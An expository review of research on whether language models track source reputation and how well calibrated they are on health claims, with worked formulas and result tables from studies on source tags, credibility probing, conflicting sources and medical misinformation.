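Real corpora contain some of the evidence that the documents with notices lacked. Dolma has about twice as many documents that reject a link between vaccines and autism as documents that support it, so labeling the supporting ones would help a model predict which side a page takes. But a neglected remedy may have few or no rebuttals, so the model would have to apply what it learned about the source from other topics. The second stage of the alias experiment tested this, and the effect was small.

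The experiments also made reliability unusually easy to learn:

| | Random tags | Websites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text per source | 1,000 definitions, repeated 20 times | From a dozen pages to millions, most of them seen about once |
| Checks on each claim | Five questions with clear answers | Often none, or rebuttals in different words |
| Reliability across topics | The same for every alias | Can vary greatly |
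| Prior knowledge | None about the alias | Often extensive |

The biggest problem may be that a source's reliability varies by topic. A supplement shop is usually right about its prices, ingredients and delivery times, and wrong mainly about what its products do. Its overall record could look good even if most of its health claims are exaggerated. Tagging each claim by both publisher and type would separate the shop's health claims from the rest, but someone would have to assign the tags.

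### Labeling false health text or deleting it

Labeling keeps useful text that deletion would lose. Whether the model also learns the false claims depends on how much the label reduces a document's influence. Suppose a label cuts that influence to a fraction $\lambda$ of the normal amount. If a developer labels every low-credibility document in the earlier vaccine example, the model endorses the claim with probability

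$$R(\lambda) = \frac{6.2 + 24.8\lambda}{61.4 + 38.6\lambda}$$

If the model ignores the label, $\lambda$ is 1 and the result is 31%. If the label halves the documents' influence, the result is 23%, and if it removes their influence, the result is 10%, the same as deleting the documents. The experiments with notices suggest that $\lambda$ is near 1 for plausible claims, but no one has estimated it for health text.

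Even a perfectly informative tag doesn't reduce $\lambda$ to zero. In the first stage of the alias experiment, the model did slightly worse on questions about aliases with a misleading definition than on those about aliases with no definition. It had learned some false information despite the tag and despite training questions that contradicted that information. By that measure, deleting the misleading definitions would have worked better than tagging them.

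Warnings on the web are also weaker than those in these experiments, because a correction often appears on a different page from the error. In one example from *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confidently repeated an invalidated scientific claim without properly accounting for the later correction. Correcting only part of a page may not be enough either. In their study of the Australian bushfires, Tian and Rizoiu found that misleading wording led models to generate the claim that people had been arrested for arson, even when the training text gave the correct count of 24.

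A developer can instead train the model on the response it should give to a false claim. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, paired 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science with corrections by fact-checkers. These pairs made up 5% of the training examples, and the rest were ordinary questions and answers. Across four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, the average rejection rate on 200 new false claims rose from 46% to 76%. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84% of false health claims, 69% of false science claims and 62% of false political claims.

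The size of the improvement is uncertain. Three of the four models improved by exactly 31.5 points, which is a surprising coincidence. More importantly, all 200 test claims were false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Raza and colleagues list excessive refusal as a question for future work. Scores on TruthfulQA also rose, by 12 points, but "no" is often the right answer on that test too.

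This method suits vaccine myths better than claims that remain scientifically unsettled. Raza and colleagues recommend using clearly discredited claims and call for more human oversight of contested ones. For probiotics in older children, the right correction would be that they "may decrease" diarrhea, but a model trained mainly to reject claims could learn to deny any benefit.

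## Whether finished models track and use source reputation

A finished model has trained on text from real publishers and on a great deal of text about them. This training can produce three abilities, which researchers test in different ways. A model may rate outlets by reputation, placing *The Lancet* above a supplement shop when someone asks. It may use that reputation when a prompt attributes a claim to the outlet. And it may retain information about which training document a fact came from. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It could rate publishers perfectly and still repeat the shop's claim about probiotics to a parent, because the parent's question names no publisher.

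### Knowing an outlet's reputation

The most detailed evidence comes from vision-language models, which read images as well as text. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, made screenshots of six neutral news articles, including one on vaccine storage, and changed the outlet's name at the top of the page. They used eight outlets, from *The New York Times* to the *National Enquirer*. For each screenshot they asked the model whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source, and calculated

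$$\text{credibility} = z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}$$

where $z_{\text{Yes}}$ and $z_{\text{No}}$ are the model's raw scores (logits) for the two answers. In their main model, which has 7 billion parameters, the average ran from 6.32 for *The New York Times* to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer*. If "yes" and "no" were the only possible answers, the model would say "yes" 99.8% of the time for the *Times* and 1% of the time for the *Enquirer*.

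The model's ranking correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, but with only eight outlets, the confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. The task was also fairly easy, since four of the outlets were respected news organizations and four were tabloids. Even so, the model ranked the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates higher.

Models did less well on a larger sample. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, had language models rate 132 news sites, spread evenly over three levels of popularity. Their ratings correlated at only 0.41 with a composite of established reliability ratings, close to the 0.50 in the audit that Eldifrawi and colleagues cite. Liao and Cao also mention an audit in which models declined to rate some outlets more often than others, depending on the outlets' popularity.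 Models probably have the most information about the outlets that people write about most, which would put a small supplement shop at a disadvantage. But these studies covered news outlets, and models may have more or less information about health publishers.

### Where a model represents reputation

Liao and Cao also looked for the point in the network where the outlet's name affects the answer. A linear probe could separate the respected outlets from the tabloids even at the first layer, simply by recognizing eight names, so that result revealed little. A probe that had to predict the credibility score of an outlet missing from its training data was more useful, and it did best at layer 19. But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. To test that, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on a *Daily Mail* page, copied its activations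 at one layer into a run on the matching *National Enquirer* page, and measured how much of the difference in credibility came with them:

$$T = \frac{\text{patched score} - \text{Enquirer score}}{\text{Mail score} - \text{Enquirer score}}$$

$T$ is 0 when copying the layer has no effect and 1 when it transfers the whole difference. It stayed near 0 through the first 60% of the model's 28 layers, jumped to 0.37 at layer 19 and approached 1 in the last layers. The judgment therefore seems to form at about layers 19 to 21. A model from another family showed a similar jump at about the same relative depth.

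Changing the model's activations also changed its judgments. The researchers found an internal direction associated with low credibility and shifted the activations along it while the model read pages from respected outlets. This cut the gap between its judgments of respected outlets and tabloids by 41%. The same direction also worked on seven outlets not used to find it, though the effect was only 61% as strong. This suggests that the model has a general representation of credibility and doesn't just store a separate judgment for each outlet.

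In another test, each article came in a well-sourced version and a version with anonymous sources and sensational wording. The outlet affected the credibility score 1.8 times as much as the sourcing did. Liao and Cao conclude that the model defers to the brand over the evidence, which overstates the result because they asked the model about the source. One badly sourced article is weak evidence that *The New York Times* is unreliable, so a sensible reader would also answer mainly from the name. The test does not show whether the model would have believed the article's claims.

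Some of this should carry over to models that read only text. The outlet's name in plain letters or a bare web domain was enough to produce the effect, while an author's byline had almost no effect in the main model. MeCo's tags are also domain names, so a pretrained model may already associate some of them with a reputation. The strength of the effect varies between models. In the smallest of the seven tested, a domain mattered far less than the article's sourcing, while in the largest it mattered three times as much. The range of scores across the eight outlets also differed nearly fivefold between two models of about the same size. Liao and Cao attribute that difference to the pretraining data, but the models also differ in design and post-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

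### Choosing between two labeled sources

To test whether models use a label, Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact. In one table, for example, a fictional person might have a different profession than in the other. Everything was invented, including the sources: government agencies, newspapers, social media accounts and private individuals. The models therefore had no prior knowledge of either the fact or the publisher. The researchers used 7,440 such conflicts, presented each in both orders, and measured how much the labels changed the probability of an answer $A$:

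$$\mathrm{SP} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a source than to one without. When both tables had sources, 11 of the models favored agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts, and government sources ranked first overall. Models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

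Repetition reversed the models' preference for government sources. The researchers set one table from a government agency against the same social media claim presented in three ways.

| Social media side | Average change in preference |
| --- | --- |
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from one account | 30.0 points |
| One table that names two accounts | 6.2 points |

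In the first two cases, all the models switched to the social media claim. In the last, they kept to the government's claim. The models responded mainly to repeated copies from the same account, which add no evidence, rather than to confirmation from a second account, which adds at least some. If a chatbot searches the web about probiotics and finds one journal abstract and five near-identical shop pages, it may therefore favor what the shop pages say, even if the abstract is labeled as coming from a journal.

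Telling models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer the same way whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

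Schuster and colleagues also ran the experiment with the added option "Can't be answered". When the tables had no sources, nine of the 13 models gave this option an average probability of 20% or less. Nothing in those prompts favored either of the other answers, so a well-calibrated model should nearly always have chosen "Can't be answered".

A label has even less effect when there is no competing source. *The SMeL Test* gave models a single unreliable document, such as a story labeled with the address of a fan fiction site, along with irrelevant pages. The models were told to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say they didn't know the answer if nothing reliable was available. Every model repeated the unreliable information more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always, although all of them could identify the better sources when asked. They did much better when a reliable document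 contradicted the unreliable one, especially if they reasoned step by step first. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. These results suggest that labels help most with popular health myths, which have many rebuttals, and least with obscure remedies that only their sellers describe.

### Revising an answer

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested a more common situation, in which a model already has an answer and then learns that a source disagrees. Their benchmark, Learn2Discern, asks a model a question with a numerical answer, then tells it that a real news site gave a particular figure and asks again. The figure is either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three. If $P_1$ is the first answer and $P_2$ the second, the size of the update is

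$$\Delta = |P_1 - P_2|$$

A model that uses reputation should make larger updates for more reliable sites. Across 13 models, up to GPT-5, and about 670,000 trials, the correlation between the size of the update and the site's reliability was only 0.02 to 0.06 for every model. In pairs of trials with the same question and the same degree of error, the more reliable site produced the larger update only 51% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. The site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, but that influence was also small.

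The model may fail because it misjudges the source, or because it judges the source correctly but doesn't use that judgment. To distinguish these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each site before answering again. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with outside ratings, which shows that they misjudged many sites. The size of their updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so they used those ratings only in part.

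Asking for a rating raised the correlation between updates and actual reliability to 0.089, still far below 0.46. One explanation is that models rated a site partly by how plausible its figure looked. A model would then give a low rating to a good site with an absurd figure and also ignore the figure, so its ratings and updates would correlate strongly even if it knew nothing about the site.

Larger and newer models did not use source reliability more, but they did get better at telling good figures from bad ones. When given a wrong figure, GPT-5 kept a correct first answer 92% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5. Low sensitivity to sources isn't always a fault, because a model that can already answer correctly gains little from weighing the source of a conflicting claim. Low sensitivity matters most when the model's confidence is low, as it should be on open health questions.

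Part of the models' difficulty may be recalling a source's reputation, because they respond more clearly when the prompt supplies a track record. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, described a fictional village with two river forecasters, one right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six models tested gave the better forecaster's new predictions 15 to 41 points more credence on a 100-point scale. Five of the six also trusted that forecaster more on unrelated explanations, such as the claim that goat pens caused a recurring summer fever, but hardly more on explanations involving spirits. Forecasting a river accurately is very little evidence of knowing what causes fevers. A model that generalizes this way could likewise treat a shop's accurate ingredient lists as a reason to believe its health claims.

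### A public health estimate with impossible statistics

A source can also seem credible because of how it writes. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same number. In the public health scenario, they estimated how common a disease was. One source, an analyst, gave either a bare estimate or one with a description of the method and a supporting statistic. The description said that wastewater measurements tracked clinical cases, and the statistic was a correlation that was either realistic or implausibly high (0.97).

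The researchers call the high figure of 0.97 structurally impossible because measurement error should limit the correlation to about 0.75. This is slightly overstated, since they also cite published values of up to 0.87, but 0.97 should still make a careful reader suspicious. The table shows how often each model identified this flaw when it reviewed the claim on its own. It also shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the model's estimate, which would be 25% if all four were weighted equally.

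| Model | Caught the flaw in isolation | Influence, realistic figure | Influence, impossible figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 84% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 62% | 68% |
| Qwen 32B | 93% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 69% | 76% |

When the analyst gave only an estimate, the analyst's share was between 29% and 44%. Adding the method and a statistic raised it sharply in every model, and the impossible statistic raised it at least as much as the realistic one. Most of the models could detect that the statistic was impossible but didn't do so while combining sources. The five models whose reasoning was available questioned the statistic there in only 1% to 6% of public health cases. When they did, four of the five usually relied on the analyst anyway.

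Method descriptions added much less influence when the analyst used technical language from an unrelated kind of study. The models were therefore sensitive to whether a method was suitable, but not to whether a result was believable.

Prompts that told the models which statistical checks to make had mixed results. The researchers scored reliance on the analyst from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the analyst). Across all three scenarios, the checklist reduced Opus's reliance by 0.39 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.18 when they were valid. Pradhan and Goley describe this kind of result as blanket skepticism, but the larger drop for impossible statistics suggests that Opus partly distinguished between the two. In Qwen, the checklist increased reliance on the analyst in both cases.

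This experiment varied how a claim was presented but not who published it, so it did not directly test the effect of reputation. It does suggest that a source could get around its reputation through presentation. A shop that describes a plausible trial of its probiotics and quotes a precise result could gain influence even if it invented the result. A reputation label would have to counteract the effect of that presentation.

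### Advice from a source with 0% accuracy

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) provides the clearest comparison with correct probabilistic reasoning. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues added hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam. They sampled up to 500 answers per question from three small reasoning models, with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters, to measure changes in probability. A professor's hint had the largest effect, but a hint from "my dog" also raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by more than 2 in two of the models. An increase of 2 would raise an answer's probability from 50% to about 88%.

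They then told two of the models how accurate the source was. Suppose a source picks the right answer out of four with probability $r$ and otherwise chooses at random among the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, its advice should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by

$$\Delta_{\text{Bayes}} = \log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

At $r = 25\%$ the source is guessing, so its advice should have no effect. Below that, the advice should make the suggested answer less likely. The table's Bayesian column gives the correct average for questions on which the model's initial probability of choosing the suggested answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The researchers selected questions with roughly this spread. Without a hint, both models chose the suggested answer 49% of the time.

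| Declared accuracy | Bayesian average | Gemma | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 73% | 79% |
| 5% | 22% | 71% | 84% |
| 25% | 50% | 72% | 85% |
| 75% | 82% | 73% | 90% |
| 95% | 94% | 75% | 94% |
| 100% | 100% | 78% | 96% |

Qwen's response was about right for a source described as 95% accurate but badly wrong for one described as 5% accurate. Gemma's response hardly depended on the stated accuracy. Both models moved toward a suggested answer even when it was certainly wrong according to the prompt. A hint that the answer was *not* X did make them choose X less often, so they could respond to a plain denial. They seem to have reacted to the suggestion itself and mostly failed to work out what low accuracy implies.

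Warnings had a similar partial effect. When a hint appeared in a web page excerpt, a notice calling the excerpt untrusted and telling the model not to rely on it reduced the hint's influence by about half, but never to zero. A hint attributed to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the suggested answer's log-odds by 0.44 on average.

Guo and colleagues suggest that post-training could be responsible. They trained a tiny model from scratch, then rewarded it for following hints from any source, and it began to follow even a source that provided no information. This doesn't show that the same thing happened in Gemma or Qwen, but if it did, changing the pretraining mix would not fix the problem. Larger models may also handle stated accuracies better, as the village experiment suggests.

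### Remembering where a fact came from

Ordinary pretraining does little to teach a model where its information came from. The model learns to predict text, and a link between a fact and its publisher helps only when the text mentions both. A model can learn that link from a news story that attributes a finding to *The Lancet*, but not from a product page that repeats the finding without attribution. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, argued that this was why the models of the time could not cite reliably. A chatbot that searches the web can cite a page that supports its answer, but the model may have learned the answer from a different source.

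Khalifa and colleagues tried to train a model directly to identify which document a fact came from. They generated 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about several fictional people, and gave every document an identifier. They continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on this text, then used half of the documents to train it to answer questions and cite the right identifier. They tested it with questions about the other half, which had appeared with their identifiers in the pretraining text but not in the citation training.

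The result depended largely on where the identifier appeared. When it came after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of test questions correctly and put the right document first for 47.3% of those correct answers, so about 42% of all questions got both a correct answer and a correct citation. The identifiers contained fragments of people's surnames, which might have revealed the answer, but random eight-digit numbers still gave 39.8%. The model cited poorly when the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, except that an identifier at the end worked reasonably well if the model first recited the rest of the document.

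Developers place domain tags at the beginning of a document, which trains a model to predict what a given source will write. To cite a source, the model must instead name it after seeing the fact. MeCo also leaves the tags out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to produce them. A model trained this way could learn how a supplement shop writes and still be unable to identify one as the source of its belief about probiotics.

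Even the successful version required repeating the identifiers, which increased the amount of training text by about 80%, and showing the model each document with its sentences in several different orders. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that developers could limit the method to sources they know to be reliable. That would help users check good answers, but it would not reveal when an answer came from an unreliable source.

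In their data, each fact appeared in only one document, while tens of thousands of documents in Dolma link vaccines to autism. If a model repeats that claim, there may be no single document it learned the claim from, and it would be more useful to ask which kinds of publisher contributed most.

Researchers can also try to identify a response's source from outside the model. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, continued pretraining nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and asked them short questions about the contents. They then trained a separate ranking system to find the article that supported each response. To keep it from just matching topics, they included decoys that covered the same subject in similar words but lacked the crucial fact. On articles held out from its training, the ranker placed a correct document in its top ten 52.2% of the time, compared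 with 37.3% for the best standard search method and well under 1% for guessing.

An auditor could use such a system to investigate why a model exaggerates the benefits of a remedy. But the system needs the right document among its candidates, and few outsiders have access to a commercial model's training data. Another limitation is that it finds documents that support an answer, whether or not the model learned from them. In this experiment the model had learned from them, because the facts existed nowhere else. For a widely circulated claim, the best-matching page could have had almost no influence on the model.

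### Why a response to labels says little about pretraining

A model can give more weight to a claim labeled "government agency" without having weighted government documents more heavily during pretraining. The label changes how the model interprets text in its prompt, while weighting during pretraining would change what the model believes when no source is named.

In the earlier example of a cooldown on different kinds of text, two models could respond to source tags in the same way, but without a tag one could endorse a link between vaccines and autism 31% of the time and the other 10%. A test that used only tagged prompts would find no difference between them, although they would give different answers to most patients.

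Schuster and colleagues found that models preferred government agencies, but the agencies in their study were fictional, so the training data contained no documents from them to weight. The models must have generalized from what they had learned about agencies in other ways, perhaps from text that describes agencies as authoritative or from post-training that rewards answers citing official sources. Neither would require a model to have learned more from each agency page than from each shop page. A model also might not learn that a publisher is unreliable until it has absorbed many of that publisher's claims. Ordinary training doesn't make it go back and revise those claims, and without a record of where they came from, it would have no direct way to find them.

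A model might weight sources differently during training and still be unable to name them or respond sensibly to their labels. The experiments with random tags suggested that a source's track record can affect what a model learns even when the source can no longer be identified from the model's activations.

To show that a model weights claims by their source, researchers must ask it questions that name no source, about claims whose origins they control. Berglund and colleagues did this with two invented news outlets, but they used fine-tuning on a small set of invented facts. None of the studies of finished models described here controlled which sources a model learned its health claims from, so they can't show whether ordinary pretraining has the same effect.

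## How well calibrated finished models are on health claims

Most patients who ask about probiotics don't mention a source, so how sure the answer sounds depends on the model's training and on any web pages the chatbot looks up. Researchers have measured how often finished models judge settled health claims correctly, how confident models are in their answers, and how closely their judgments match experts' grades of the evidence. Hardly any study measures more than one of these. None of the studies below varied the pretraining data, so they don't show how much of what models say comes from the sources in that data.

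### Accuracy on settled claims

Early chatbots often supported false health claims. Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions*, asked four systems about 1,945 claims, most of which fact-checkers had already rated. When the question was neutral, the systems supported between 23% (Microsoft's Bing Copilot) and 32% (OpenAI's InstructGPT) of the false claims. The researchers also asked leading questions, as Jia and colleagues later did, and their most extreme prompts demanded an article citing evidence for the claim. Given those prompts, GPT-4 supported 60% of the false claims, while Bing Copilot, which combined GPT-4 with web search, supported 28%.

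The scoring counted a model's answer as wrong if it called the evidence uncertain for a claim labeled true, such as "Probiotics help with Irritable Bowel Syndrome".

Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, on two larger sets of claims. One set, tested in 21 languages, contained 1,975 nutrition and health claims that UK or EU regulators had authorized. On average, the models accepted about 97% of them in English, 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. Every claim in this set was true, so a model that always answered "supported" would have scored 100%. The results show how readily models accept official claims in each language, but not whether they can tell true claims from false ones.

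The other set contained 9,088 English claims that journalists had rated true or false. Error rates ranged from about 28% for the best models to 44% for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. Phi-4 probably did worse than it would have by answering "true" every time, since that would give an error rate of about 37% on the collection these claims came from, which has 6,176 true claims and 3,570 false ones.

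The models made the fewest errors on text from Fox News and the CDC and the most on abstracts from Nature's website. The result for Nature is surprising if credible sources are supposed to help. Garg and Fetzer suggest that news and agency pages are common in training data while paywalled journal text is rare, and that developers trained models specifically to handle COVID-19 myths. They also point out that news claims are short and definite, while an abstract puts several hedged findings into one sentence. The study can't separate these explanations. Upweighting journals could address a shortage of journal text, but it wouldn't make hedged abstracts easier to label as true or false.

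Garg and Fetzer left out the claims that journalists had rated "unproven" or "mixture", which are the closest to open scientific questions. They also did not measure the models' confidence, but they asked each question three times and took the majority answer, so how often the three answers agreed could serve as a crude measure of confidence.

### False claims in hospital notes and on social media

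In a 2026 *Lancet Digital Health* study, Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested whether the setting of a false claim affects how often models accept it. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports more than 3.4 million prompts across 20 models, but *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the lead researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, reports over a million prompts across nine models. Physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. One note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk. The researchers also used 140 health rumors from online forums and 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians had written and checked.

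The prompts asked the models to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information. Models accepted the false recommendation in about 46% of the discharge notes but accepted only about 9% of the forum rumors, according to Particle News' *Lancet study finds popular chatbots endorse harmful medical myths when phrased clinically*.

The researchers conclude that models treat confident medical language as true by default. That may be part of the explanation, but models rarely accepted the false claims in the physicians' scenarios, which were also clinical. The notes and the forum posts also differed in more than style. In a discharge note, one bad line is easy to miss among many sound instructions. Popular rumors tend to have many rebuttals online, while the cold-milk advice may have hardly any. If so, the gap would partly reflect the support ratio in the training data. Putting the same false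 claims in both settings would separate these effects.

The researchers also varied the argument that came with each claim. Across all the material, models accepted almost a third of the false claims when the prompt was neutral and about an eighth when it appealed to the claim's popularity. Appeals to authority increased acceptance. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. Accounts of the study include no measure of how confident the models were.

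### Matching the experts' grades

For open questions, the best-known health test is by Lacombe and colleagues, who used the cancer groups of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC). The only model in this test was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a reasoning step, it chose the right group 66.9% of the time. Its average rating was 15.6% higher than the experts', so it presumably treated many exposures as more certain to cause cancer than the evidence allows.

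Longer reasoning made both results worse. Accuracy fell to 62.4% as soon as the model could reason before answering, and was 62.2% with the largest budget, 24,576 tokens. Overconfidence grew to 35.6% at a budget of 320 tokens. Lacombe and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may introduce spurious arguments. The drop in accuracy is about twice its standard error if the two runs are treated as independent samples, so it is probably real for this model. But one model from 2025 is weak evidence about reasoning in general.

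The 66.9% accuracy is also hard to interpret. IARC publishes its classifications, so the model may have remembered many of them from training. Lacombe and colleagues don't report the accuracy of always choosing the most common group, which would show how much of the 66.9% required any knowledge.

Their larger test covered 300 climate statements that experts had graded from low to very high confidence. The best model without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the experts' grade 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% for three people without climate expertise. Most models were overconfident, especially about statements that experts had graded low or medium. If models treat health claims the same way, patients would need to be most cautious about answers on claims with low or medium grades.

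With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this as evidence that access to information matters more than reasoning. However, the climate reports print the grade after each statement, and the paper describes no step to keep those reports out of the search results, so the model may have looked up the answer. Looking it up would still help a user whose exact question an expert panel has graded, but it wouldn't show that the model can weigh evidence.

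A much larger study of medical claims suggests that models may encode the strength of evidence without being able to state it. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) covers 45,134 claims and 22 open models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. The claims, each graded on one of three scales, came from randomized trials, national recommendations on preventive care, and a catalog of established practices that later evidence overturned. The researchers could recover a claim's grade from a model's internal activations, but when they asked the same models to state the grade, the answers were no better than chance.

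If this holds for probiotics, a model could represent the evidence as stronger for younger children than for older ones and still describe both in the same way. But recovering a grade doesn't prove that a model understands evidence, because the wording of a claim can reveal its grade. In the climate test, OpenAI's o3 model wrote a short program that graded statements by words such as "suggest" and "very likely", and the program was right 40.7% of the time. The clinical study's researchers recognize that they have to separate evidence strength from such cues.

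### Weighing experimental results

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested newer models on biology experiments. They gave each model up to 16 experimental results and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. A typical hypothesis was that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. Half of the hypotheses were true, so a forecaster who always said 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25.

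Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did not score significantly better than that. They gave a randomly chosen true hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one about three quarters of the time, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But their probabilities were too low on average, which the researchers call underconfidence. Some of this could be reasonable skepticism, because most hypotheses of this kind may be false outside a balanced test. However, telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made them worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones.

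These models were underconfident, while those in the climate test and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the cancer test were overconfident. Whether a model is over- or underconfident therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model, and lowering confidence everywhere would make some answers worse.

Igoe and colleagues then trained an open 30-billion-parameter model with a reward based on the Brier score. It became better calibrated than both frontier models and also got better at ranking hypotheses. When they trained a version on two fields of biology and tested it on a third, the improvement in calibration carried over, but the improvement in ranking did not. Post-training can apparently teach a model how high its probabilities should generally be, but knowing which claims deserve confidence takes knowledge of the subject. A better choice of pretraining sources could supply some of that knowledge.

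### Whether authority or evidence changes a model's mind

A well-calibrated model should also change its confidence by the right amount when given new evidence. Qi and Lerman (2026) tested this in *Confident but Conflicted* with 12 health claims. Four were clearly false (for example, that childhood vaccines cause autism). Four exaggerated something real (for example, that high doses of vitamin C drastically shorten a cold). The other four were reasonable but stated in absolute terms (for example, that walking 10,000 steps a day has no added benefit over 7,500).

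Each model first rated its agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale. It then saw a counterclaim from one of four sources: an anonymous Reddit user, a dietitian, a Johns Hopkins professor or the WHO. The source cited one of four kinds of study, from a pilot with 24 people and no control group to a randomized trial of 8,200 people that three laboratories had replicated. Qi and Lerman used all 16 combinations, so they could vary authority and evidence separately. They scored the change as

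$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{d\,(s_1 - s_0)}{a \cdot e}$$

TE is trust elasticity, $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the ratings before and after, and $a$ and $e$ are the levels of authority and evidence, each from 1 to 4. The sign $d$ makes rating changes toward the counterclaim positive.

All four models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok-3 and GPT-4o) had average scores close to zero on false claims, and Qi and Lerman describe them as immune to persuasion on those claims. But dividing by $a \cdot e$ makes large changes look small. A four-point change gives a score of only 0.25 when the source is the WHO and the evidence is a randomized trial.

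The paper doesn't directly compare the effects of authority and evidence, but for Grok-3, multiplying the published scores by $a \cdot e$ recovers the actual changes in points. The table gives the average change for the weakest and strongest level of each factor.

| Claims | Reddit user | WHO | Pilot study | Randomized trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly false | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
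| Overstated | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

Better evidence moved Grok-3 more than greater authority did, as it should. When the WHO cited the randomized trial, the model moved at least four points toward each of the four false claims, including the one about vaccines. A shift that large would take the model from any level of disagreement to agreement, but Qi and Lerman write that Grok-3 never reversed its position on these claims.

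A shift that large isn't necessarily a mistake. If the WHO really announced that a large, replicated trial had linked vaccines to autism, a sensible reader would take it seriously. Here, though, it would have been better to doubt that the announcement was genuine. The experiment can't show whether a model weighs evidence properly or accepts whatever the prompt reports.

Llama's response to weak evidence is harder to defend. On the claim that stretching before intense exercise doesn't help performance, it moved six points after an anonymous Reddit user cited the 24-person pilot. Six points is the full length of the scale, so the model must have switched sides, and the paper's main text counts the move as persuasion. The appendix describes it as backfire, meaning a stronger commitment to the original view, but appears to have left out the sign correction. Each model wrote its own counterclaims,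 so some of the differences between models may come from how persuasive those were.

Qi and Lerman also asked each model for its confidence and compared that with how concentrated its internal probabilities were. Larger gaps between the two went with larger changes in position in Qwen (a correlation of 0.18) but not in Llama (0.04), and even in Qwen the gap accounts for only about 3% of the variation. Both measures come from the model itself, so the gap doesn't show whether either one fits the evidence.

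### Calibration before and after post-training

None of these health studies compared a model before and after post-training. The clearest recent comparison comes from a general exam. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of open models on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Each pair consisted of a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version. The researchers took confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens. The averages across the six pairs were:

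| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained only | 68.1% | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Post-training made the models more accurate but much less well calibrated. How much calibration worsened varied widely by model. In the chat format, calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B. Two models trained on the same health text could therefore differ greatly in confidence because their developers post-trained them differently.

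The researchers also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. Pretrained models did badly on this test too, with an average error of 0.39, and instruction-tuned models in the chat format did worse, at 0.61. The test was demanding because each model had to rate all four options as possible answers, and three of them were always wrong. A model that said 90% every time would have an error of 0.65, only slightly worse than the instruction-tuned models.

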